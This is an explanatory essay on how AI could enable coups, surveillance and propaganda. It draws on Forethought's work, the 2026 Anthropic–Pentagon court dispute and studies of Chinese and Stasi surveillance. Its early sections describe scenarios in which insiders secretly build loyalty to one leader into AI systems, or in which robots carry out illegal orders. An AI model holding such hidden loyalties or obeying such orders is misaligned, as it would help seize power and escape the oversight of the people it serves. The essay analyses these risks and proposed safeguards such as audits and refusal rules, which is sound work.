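Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the soldiers who carry out a coup, the officials who run the country afterwards and the workers whose strike might otherwise defeat it. The new ruler could even use AI to replace the allies who helped him take power. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt such a coup.

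The simplest danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader, which could come about without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a standoff with a rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but in the rush nobody settles which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Someone at the company that made the system could also build in the loyalty secretly. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than human experts at strategy, weapons design or cyber attack, and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

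Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that all of this required AI much more capable than what then existed. AI has improved very quickly since, but for an openly or secretly loyal AI workforce to take over, governments would also have to give it important posts, and no army has yet replaced its infantry with machines. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so the argument depends on AI removing whatever prevents them. AI could do that if the main obstacle is that soldiers and officials would refuse to take part, but it would make less difference if the main obstacle is that hardly anyone in these countries, including the generals, regards a coup as a legitimate way to take power.

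A ruler may not need to replace officials to stop them from resisting. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Stanford University researcher Nagawa (2026) calls civil servants a neglected source of democratic resilience. An official who thinks an order is an abuse of power can work slowly, leak the order to a journalist or refuse outright. The quieter methods succeed because politicians cannot see exactly what their officials believe or do. Nagawa argues that AI is making this easier to see, because it can combine and analyse staff records that used to be kept in separate systems. Illiberal leaders can then identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. She recommends updating the laws that protect civil servants.

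An official told to cut off funds to a town that voted for the opposition can stall by asking for a legal opinion, waiting for it, and then finding that a form is missing. This used to look like ordinary bureaucracy to her minister, but software that compared her pace with her colleagues' might show that she is slow only with orders of this kind. It might also flag an official who was slow because the orders were badly drafted, so a leader who dismissed people on such evidence would lose competent staff along with disloyal ones. He might still gain more from the fear among those who remained than he lost by dismissing good staff.

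Existing law is one defence against both dangers. German law forbids soldiers to obey an order that would involve committing a crime. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the federal army from policing civilians, although the Insurrection Act gives the president a broad exception. These laws still apply to a commander who uses a machine. But they work partly because each soldier fears punishment and can think about the order himself, and punishment does not deter a machine. If a hundred soldiers must each decide whether an order is legal, some may refuse, but a hundred copies of the same AI system will probably all decide the same way.

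Developers could train that system to refuse. Forethought recommends that AI companies write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and have independent teams test whether the models comply. It also recommends that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers so that nobody can direct enough of it to take power. If identical copies of a system reliably refused illegal orders, they would be a better safeguard than the same number of frightened conscripts. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, and it is often unclear at the time whether an order is legal. For example, a president who postpones an election will usually have a lawyer who says the postponement is lawful. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a powerful leader could dismantle many of the safeguards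 on his way to power, but think he could not remove others, such as terms of service that the technology itself enforces.

Members of the existing elite also have a reason to resist, and selectorate theory suggests how strong it is. In the coalition of 500, each member gets 5 units from the public good. If they learn that AI will soon let the ruler manage with 50, and nobody knows who will keep a place, each has a one-in-ten chance of 20 units. That is worth 2 on average, so all 500 should try to stop it. A coalition of ten would be no better for them, since a one-in-fifty chance of 100 units is also worth 2. The reasoning fails for people who are sure of a place, and a clever ruler would guarantee places to 50 members before the other 450 noticed. It also assumes that the 450 can act while he still needs them.

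### One developer's lead

The people with the most loyal and capable AI workforce might work for a company rather than a state. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders of enterprises that large have to persuade many people that the work is worth doing, or at least tolerable. AI could let a small group attempt projects on that scale without persuading anyone else. If one company automated AI research before its rivals, its systems might improve themselves so quickly that the rivals never caught up.

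However, power starts out well dispersed. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than about a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%. Rivals may also catch up if self-improvement slows down. Many developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. This makes it harder for one company to deny AI to everyone else. But running a model at scale takes many advanced chips, which few companies can make, so a citizens' group with a free copy of a good model is still at a disadvantage against a government that can run a million copies.

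Competition keeps any single company from dominating, but it also gives armies and companies a reason to automate before they have adequate safeguards, for fear that a rival will do it first. Even with several equally powerful AI developers, every ruler could need far fewer people.

States can restrain a leading developer more directly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The legal-affairs site Lawfare explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. This counts against the idea that a technical lead puts a company beyond a government's control. It is less reassuring about power concentration in general, because an executive branch that can switch off the best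 AI overnight has considerable power itself.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The companies that supply AI to a government can also refuse some of its requests, and a dispute in 2026 tested how effective such a refusal is. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

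On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers it considers open to spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

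The government's case begins with who should decide how the military uses AI. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Nobody elected the company, and if its models ran a large part of the armed forces, a right to veto lawful operations would itself concentrate power. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) adds a practical argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks the military faces too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. If so, the two sides were fighting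 over who sets the limits, and the government could have accepted these ones with little immediate effect on its plans.

Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and that it based its limits on what it knew about how its models fail. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to kill without human supervision. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law protects people less than it appears to. The company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

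Anthropic's refusal was weaker than a soldier's because the two bans were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A supplier that refuses alone can expect to be replaced, as General Xu was in 1989.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government could punish Anthropic for its refusal as well as take its business elsewhere. Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck it down under one of them. She ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the government had backed away from its claim that the company had a secret way into deployed systems, and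 had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May one of those two judges, Gregory Katsas, said the model was still unpredictable, and the other, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a fair worry about any AI system in a war, and it applies equally to the models of companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms, so it does little to explain why Anthropic alone should be a risk.

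A central question in the case was whether a supplier must have bad intentions to count as a supply chain risk. The law refers to someone who might "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority considered only a supplier's conduct, not its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. She argued that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce contract terms the Pentagon finds unreasonable is a risk.

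People who fear coups want military AI systems to stop when a president gives them an illegal order. The appeals court treated the possibility that a model would stop as a danger to national security. Both positions are reasonable, because a system that can refuse to take part in a coup can also refuse a legitimate mission by mistake. A court could distinguish a refusal required by Congress from one chosen by a company, but only if Congress passed a law requiring such refusals.

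On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands unless the full court reverses it or the Supreme Court steps in.

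## AI surveillance and its limits

Mass surveillance of Americans was one of the two uses of Claude that Anthropic refused to permit. An authoritarian ruler has a particular reason to want surveillance. People who fear their government do not tell it what they think, so frightening his critics into silence makes them harder to identify.

### Why rulers don't know what people think

Preference falsification means expressing, under social or official pressure, a political view one does not hold. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In its model, everyone has a private preference, how they would vote in a secret ballot, and a public preference, the side they take when others are watching. Siding with a strong government brings rewards, but people who dislike the government suffer psychologically from pretending to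 support it. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer and pretending becomes less worthwhile.

Suppose ten people work in a government office and all of them privately want the president gone. The boldest is willing to protest alone. The second and third will each join once they see two people protesting, the fourth needs to see three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see nine. The boldest protests alone because nobody is willing to be second. But if the second person becomes slightly angrier and is willing to join a single protester, the third will join them, then the fourth, and so on until all ten are protesting. Before that change, the president would have seen one protester and nine employees who appeared loyal.

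In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, sixteen months before he fled the country. Kuran reports that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would fall. Kuran adds that Lenin, speaking in Switzerland early in 1917, predicted that his generation would not live to see revolution in Russia, though it began within weeks.

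*The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) looks at the same problem from the ruler's side, and argues that the more he threatens people, the less he knows about what they think, and so the more reason he has to be afraid. A dictator can make people worship him but cannot tell whether they mean it. Greek cities, for example, regularly sent the emperor Nero every available prize for lyre playing, and he decided that only the Greeks really listened to music and left Rome to perform for them.

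Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, built a mathematical model to check whether that conclusion follows. Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, and that a popular ruler always draws a cheering crowd. Under a mild government, an unpopular ruler might draw one only 10% of the time, so a cheering crowd raises the chance that he is popular to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 87%. Under a harsh government, an unpopular ruler might draw one 90% of the time. The same calculation then gives 43%, barely above the original 40%, so the ruler learns almost nothing from the cheers.

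Repression can make a ruler less secure by hiding how much opposition he faces. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled for him in Bucharest. He was visibly shocked when people jeered, and within four days he was dead. A ruler who can't gauge the opposition must either call out his security forces, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, or leave them in barracks and hope. But more repression doesn't always have this effect. Gehlbach and colleagues find that a sufficiently repressive ruler can be safe without knowing much, because he already pays his forces and can send them out at every hint of trouble.

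They also show that a ruler can ease the dilemma with partly competitive elections, which persuade opponents that he has support. But he can keep what he learns from surveillance to himself. A ruler who reads people's private messages may discover that nine in ten despise him, while each of those people still believes that the others are loyal.

### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, shows how much a state could learn by using people to watch people. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) puts its size in the 1980s at about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers. The BStU, the Stasi files archive, gives higher figures of 91,015 employees and 189,000 informers for 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) traces the higher informer figure to the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, whose research raised an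 earlier estimate of 174,000. On the BStU's figures, the Stasi had one employee or informer for every 57 people in a country of 16 million. China would need about 25 million employees and informers to match that ratio.

Informers kept their ordinary jobs and met secretly with a Stasi officer to report on friends, colleagues and neighbours. The Stasi chose its informers and generally turned volunteers away. It preferred quiet punishments to trials. A student it suspected might lose a university place, a worker might never get promoted, and relatives often got into trouble too. Officers also ruined critics' reputations by spreading distorted stories with enough truth to be believable.

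Lichter and colleagues studied the long-run effects of Stasi surveillance on people. They could not simply compare heavily and lightly watched places, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. Instead, they compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. These counties had much the same policies but different numbers of informers, because the central government in Berlin made nearly all political decisions while the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to spy.

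After reunification, people from the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less and took less part in politics. An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, which is over a third of the average, lowered monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. These estimates depend on the counties along a district border having been otherwise alike. That is plausible because the government drew the districts hurriedly and unsystematically in 1952, although officials did consider where certain industries were.

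A ruler who knows exactly who his opponents are still needs people willing to use force against them. The Stasi's information did not save the East German government. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass.

### What AI adds

Cameras and phone taps produced more material than police could review long before AI worked well. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) observes that London has cameras everywhere but hardly anyone watches the recordings, even when the victim of a bike theft wants them to. AI can watch them. Facial-recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person, then searches a database of identity photographs for the closest match. To illustrate the scale involved, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites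 a system ordered in 2018 by a city police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang, which had to cover at least 30 million people, most of the province's population.

A name is more useful when police can link it to other records. Software can match a face at a station to a phone that was there in the same minute, and the phone to payments, messages and a home address. Ball explains that American agencies can legally buy much of this data in bulk. Someone who once used an anonymous social media account to log in to a delivery service may have connected that account to their real name.

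Until recently, understanding what people wrote and said was the most expensive part of surveillance. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, could gather far more than it could analyse. Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks about the agency, recalls that after spending billions of dollars on mass collection, it could point to one success, detecting a donation of $8,500 to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab.

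If 100 million adults each send 50 messages of 20 words a day, they write 100 billion words daily. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so a government would need more than 830,000 readers. At ten cents per million words, a small language model could process them all for $10,000 a day. It can also translate dialects, transcribe phone calls, and detect sarcasm that a search for banned words would miss.

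The last step is to rank people by how likely they are to cause trouble. A model combines each person's records into a score, and police start with the highest scores. In an interview with Cheung (2024) for *The Wire China*, the political scientist Minxin Pei distinguished repression after an event from repression before it, which he calls preventive. Ranking is mainly useful for preventive repression, because police don't need to predict who will march once a march has begun. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) uses a game-theoretic model in which new technology helps both protesters and the state. It finds that the technology may still strengthen authoritarian control by making preventive repression easier.

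AI surveillance still needs people to act on it. Pei attributes political control in China less to facial recognition than to the Communist Party's human organisation. Some Chinese cities use GPS and body cameras to check that their neighbourhood "grid workers" actually patrol, and *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) reports that protests fell in those cities.

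Software may also do less damage to society than informers did. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, ran a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Digital and in-person surveillance both discouraged them from civic activity, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce their trust in other people or the government's legitimacy. Cameras, unlike informers, don't give people a reason to suspect their friends. A ruler could therefore get what the Stasi got without making people as distrustful or, if Lichter and colleagues are right, as poor. But *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combines another survey experiment in China with 50 interviews, finds that support for digital control falls significantly when people learn how it works, especially if they feel it is aimed at them.

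### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps an authoritarian government keep order. They used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other public security bodies bought from facial-recognition firms.

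Police in China bought more AI surveillance technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so police seem to have been reacting to the unrest rather than expecting it. But something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both the protests and the spending. A second estimate therefore used unrest that was partly due to chance. Rain and thunder affect whether people go out to protest, so each prefecture's unrest was predicted from 18 kinds of weather measurement, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

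It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest buy more AI, which would make it look less effective in a simple comparison. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect where police already owned more AI. An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by about half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, as one would expect if nobody had time to watch the footage.

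The result does not seem to arise simply because cities that like new technology are better run and have fewer protests. The researchers checked this with a placebo test, which repeats an analysis using something that should have no effect. They used purchases from facial-recognition firms by Chinese hospitals, schools and public banks. If good local government explained the result, these purchases should also have appeared to reduce unrest, but the estimate was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A history of unrest did not explain the result either.

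Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI lowers the cost of control, since the departments seem to have needed fewer officers on the street.

The firms also gained. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Police data may be part of the reason, because a company can use what it learns from millions of faces to build other products. Beraja and colleagues call the result an "AI-tocracy", in which spending on repression funds innovation and the innovation makes repression more effective.

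The finding about later unrest is the least certain. Unlike the weather, AI purchases were not random, and police who bought more AI may also have become stricter in other ways. The result held when the researchers accounted for police hiring, but it is imprecise, and in some versions of the analysis it only just passes a loose test of statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues conclude only that AI provides part of the government's coercive power, and they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Fewer protests may reflect compliance rather than loyalty.

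The study is now dated, because its data end in 2020 and describe software that could recognise a person but not understand a conversation. The desk officers police hired in those years had to interpret the software's output, and a language model can do much of that work. It can read a suspect's messages, summarise ten years of records and suggest whom to question next. It can also talk to people. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build up a posting history over months and then join activists' private chat groups. The scenario is hypothetical, but he argues that the technology for it already exists and that only policy and budgets prevent it. Chatbots are another possible source of information, since people confide in them, and the philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that language models could "just as easily be snitches".

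### Arrests in place of public services

Surveillance may also change what a government does for people who never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), Xu divides a dictator's opponents into radicals, who might organise a protest, and moderates, who might join one. Since the dictator cannot tell them apart, he cannot arrest only the radicals. He can instead provide public services for everybody, which does not win over the radicals but keeps the moderates from joining a protest. If surveillance lets him identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper and he has less need to keep everyone else content.

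Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police programme of databases, internet monitoring and later street cameras that China introduced county by county from 2001. He compared how counties changed after they got the system with how others changed over the same period. Local governments with the system spent more on public security and held more political prisoners. They spent less on welfare and agriculture and provided fewer other public goods. The government may have chosen to start with counties where it expected trouble, which would exaggerate the effect on arrests. Xu tried to correct for this by matching similar counties and allowing for their earlier spending, and his results held.

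If Xu's theory is right, people who tolerate a dictator because food is cheap have reason to worry about surveillance even if it doesn't target them. Once the police can find the few people who might lead protests, the ruler has less reason to keep food cheap for everyone else. Surveillance could therefore make people's basic needs less secure even if AI causes no job losses. Xu's theory applies to stable dictatorships without large oil revenues. A ruler with plenty of money might well pay for both policing and cheap food.

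### The calibration dilemma

All of this assumes that the software picks out the right people. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that it never can. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, a score above which police treat someone as a threat. With a low threshold, police catch more real opponents but also more harmless people (false positives), who may then turn against the government. With a high threshold, they leave more harmless people alone but miss more real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

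False positives are a serious problem for AI surveillance because organisers are rare. In a country of 100 million adults, of whom 10,000 are organising against the government, a detector that catches 99% of organisers finds 9,900. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it adds 999,900 people. Police then have a list of about a million names, and only about 1% of them are organisers.

If the false positive rate were 0.01%, the list would have about 20,000 names and half would be organisers. But police can't achieve this just by raising the threshold on the same detector, because they would miss more organisers. If the stricter setting caught only 60%, 4,000 organisers would remain free, which is plenty to start a protest.

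Anastasopoulos and Lian think the dilemma is permanent, even with more data and better engineering. They are right that no detector will be perfect, but checking the people it flags could greatly reduce the errors. A language model could read the complete file of each of the million people on the list. If it correctly confirmed 95% of the organisers and wrongly confirmed 1% of the rest, about 19,400 names would remain, almost half of them organisers. A second check with the same accuracy would leave 8,935 organisers and only 100 harmless people.

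| Method | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged | Organisers as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 1% false positives | 9,900 | 100 | 999,900 | 1% |
| Better detector with 0.01% false positives | 9,900 | 100 | 9,999 | 50% |
| First detector at a stricter threshold | 6,000 | 4,000 | 9,999 | 38% |
| First detector, then one AI check | 9,405 | 595 | 9,999 | 48% |
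| First detector, then two AI checks | 8,935 | 1,065 | 100 | 99% |

Human officers could do these checks too, and the Stasi did something similar. But if each file took an officer a day and a new list arrived every month, the first round of checks would take about 55,000 officers. At a dollar per file, an AI system would do the same work for around $12 million a year.

The last two rows of the table assume that each check makes mistakes independently of the others. But a student with no interest in politics might share a flat with an organiser, use the same wifi and go to the same cafés. If the detector flags her because of those records, a language model reading the same records may well agree. If a check wrongly confirmed half of the harmless people instead of 1%, about half a million of them would still be on the list. More checks help only if they use new information, such as what she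 says in private.

People also change their behaviour to avoid surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe Chinese citizens who wear masks, write in code and move from public posts to private chats. An organiser who learns that the detector looks for phones gathering in one place will tell everyone to leave theirs at home. Language models can decode slang much better than a list of banned words, but they can't analyse a conversation that nobody recorded. The ruler also has to choose between secrecy and deterrence. People write honestly when they don't know that he reads their messages, but then the surveillance doesn't frighten them. Once they know, they become afraid and stop writing what they think, so he faces Wintrobe's problem again. Payments and movements are harder to fake than opinions, but they are weaker evidence of what someone believes.

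Local officials have their own reasons to distort the results, because Beijing judges them by how well they prevent protests and petitions. An official who will lose his job over one protest, but faces no penalty for harassing a thousand harmless people, will set the threshold for flagging people as low as he can. He may also hide the protests that occur, in which case the central government will train its next system on false records.

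A deeper problem is that preventive repression destroys the evidence of its mistakes. If police detain a woman because her score is high, and she then organises nothing, they can say that the detention worked. Nobody can measure the rate of false positives, because nobody finds out what she would have done if left free. The table makes the problem look simpler than it is, because no ruler has those figures. And if Kuran is right, there may be no fixed group of dangerous people to find. In the office of ten, nine employees were harmless until one of them became slightly angrier, and then they all protested.

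The dilemma will probably last, but its severity will vary as the state and its opponents adapt to each other. AI currently favours the state by making it easy to check on people, at least those who do most things on their phones.

The dilemma also restrains a ruler only if his mistakes hurt him. Chinese police in Xinjiang, the homeland of the mostly Muslim Uyghur minority, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to combine personal records and flag people as suspicious. According to government documents that journalists obtained in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to "education and training" camps within days. A government worried about false positives would not act this way. It was probably not worried because the anger of a small and heavily policed minority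 posed little threat to it.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's Covid restrictions, which affected the whole population. In November 2022 people across China protested against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained nothing to censor. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". This shows that the Chinese government will retreat if it burdens too many people at once. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the lockdowns restricted whole cities rather than people whom an algorithm had singled out, and the economy was also suffering. A ruler can also reduce the danger of false positives by responding mildly, since a million visits from a polite local official probably would not start a revolution, as a million arrests might.

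### Where governments use AI surveillance

By late 2026 both democracies and dictatorships were using AI surveillance tools. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems: Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, the SlimmeCheck system in the Netherlands, Israel's Lavender, China's IJOP and Russia's Sfera. They found that many of the features that enable authoritarian practices were present under both types of government, although they had expected these to vary greatly. The shared features included police use of records that other agencies had collected for other purposes, and human checks that staff did not carry out properly. The six systems are not a representative sample, because they were chosen for having plenty of public documentation in English.

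China has the most complete surveillance system. Police there can combine identity databases, street cameras and phone records with a dense network of party members and paid neighbourhood workers. The government also supervises private companies' algorithms. Since March 2022 it has required large platforms whose recommendation systems could affect public opinion to file details of those systems in a national registry and update them when the systems change. Anastasopoulos and Lian read this requirement as a sign that officials are still struggling over how much error to tolerate.

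Moscow police use Sfera to recognise faces in the metro. In 2022 they used it to stop known activists at stations on days when the authorities expected protests, which is preventive repression in Pei's sense. The activists had already made their views public, so the system only had to find them, which is much easier than identifying unknown opponents. The calibration dilemma therefore hardly arises.

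American surveillance is more fragmented. Flock's cameras record passing cars, and police departments can search one another's records. Ball links to a 404 Media report about officers who used the network to follow a man across state lines and create a pretext for searching his car for cannabis. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from brokers without a warrant. Sania and colleagues warn that fragmented systems can escape oversight because no single body is responsible for them. But fragmentation also makes it harder for one person to take control of everything, and American journalists and courts can expose abuses. Ball is less reassured, because language models are very good at combining scattered records.

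Amsterdam designed SlimmeCheck to flag welfare applications that deserved investigation, and tried hard to make it fair. The city dropped it after a pilot failed to show that it was fair and effective. Amsterdam could measure the system's false positives because caseworkers investigated the flagged applications and the city had to answer to a council and the press. A police chief who reports such a failure to a dictator may lose his job, so the dictator is less likely to hear about it.

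Many governments buy AI surveillance systems from abroad. Beraja and colleagues studied Chinese firms using a bibliography of AI surveillance purchases in 75 countries from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Huawei sold Laos a "safe city" system in 2015, but German and Israeli companies are also among the sellers. The researchers identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found that a firm became about three times as likely to start exporting after it won a police contract in a place with recent unrest. Chinese repression has therefore helped develop products that other governments can buy.

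An imported surveillance system may work less well than it does in China. After deadly protests in Uganda in November 2020, police said they had used their Huawei cameras to track down suspects, so the equipment can help a government that already has willing police. But if Pei is right that human organisation matters more than facial recognition, a country that buys the cameras gets the less important part. The Chinese Communist Party took decades to build its network of local informants and party cells. Language models may help importers build their own faster, because they can read reports and keep files, which poorer states have often done badly. They can't yet replace a neighbourhood official who knows which family has a grievance and can visit them that evening.

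## AI persuasion and propaganda

Most people in a dictatorship never organise opposition, so the police have little reason to visit them, and the ruler reaches them mainly through messages. He may want these messages to change what people believe, or only to show them how strong he is, distract them, or keep them from acting together. AI helps with some of these aims much more than others, so proof that chatbots are persuasive would only partly answer how useful AI is for propaganda.

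### What rulers want from propaganda

Propaganda can be useful to a government even when people dislike it. Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* reports a survey experiment using heavy-handed messages from a Chinese propaganda campaign. The messages worsened people's opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest, because they signaled the state's power. Huang thinks the loss of support could hurt the government in the long run. Slogans on every wall are impressive because only a government could have put them there. AI may add little to this effect, since anyone can fill a website with generated text.

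Distraction depends more on volume. The Chinese government has long paid people to pose as ordinary citizens online, known as the 50c party after a rumour that they earn 50 Chinese cents a post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, examined 43,757 of these posts, found in emails that a blogger had published from the propaganda office of one district, Zhanggong. The writers almost never argued with anybody, although most journalists and scholars had assumed that they argued with the government's critics. They mostly cheered for China or the Communist Party's revolutionary history. The posts came in bursts, often around events that might lead to protests.

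To find out whether the same thing happened elsewhere, the researchers identified likely 50c authors across China and asked them, in flattering terms, whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of authors whom the leak had already exposed and 19% of ordinary users. King and colleagues estimate that the government fabricated about 448 million posts in 2013. They assumed that other districts produced as many posts per internet user as Zhanggong did, and nobody knows how many readers the posts distracted. If each post has 50 words and a language model writes a million words for a dollar, AI could produce that many posts for about $22,000.

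A ruler who wants to stop people from coordinating mostly removes messages instead of sending them. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that posts about the artist Ai Weiwei surged after police arrested him in April 2011, and so did deletions. King, Pan and Roberts found in their earlier study of censorship that censors deleted about 80% of posts on events that might bring out a crowd, but only about 10% of posts on other subjects.

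This makes sense if most people already know what is wrong with their government. In the office of ten, where everyone privately wanted the president gone, news that two colleagues were about to march could have changed far more than another story about his corruption. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) re-examined the evidence and questioned how tolerant the censors were, since the government had sometimes invited the public to comment on its policies. Even so, few people dispute that the censors were especially worried about crowds. Language models can now do most of the reading that censorship requires.

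### Radio and the Nazi vote

It is harder to tell whether propaganda changes beliefs, because people tend to listen to what they already agree with. Germany around 1930 is an unusually good test case, since the same radio network carried opposite messages within a few years. Until 1929 it broadcast mainly cultural and educational programmes. The government then added political news slanted in its own favour, and gave the Nazis and Communists no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party used the radio heavily in the March election campaign.

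*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses the location and power of transmitters to calculate signal strength in each locality, then compares how the Nazi vote changed in places with better and worse reception. Radio hurt the Nazis while the government controlled the news, but helped them once they controlled the radio. The paper estimates that without radio, the party would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. Five weeks of Nazi broadcasts therefore account for about a quarter of the party's gains since November 1932.

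The comparison would be misleading if places with good reception were turning towards or away from the Nazis for other reasons. But reception was unrelated to outcomes from before radio carried political news, and few other causes would have changed direction at the same time as the broadcasts.

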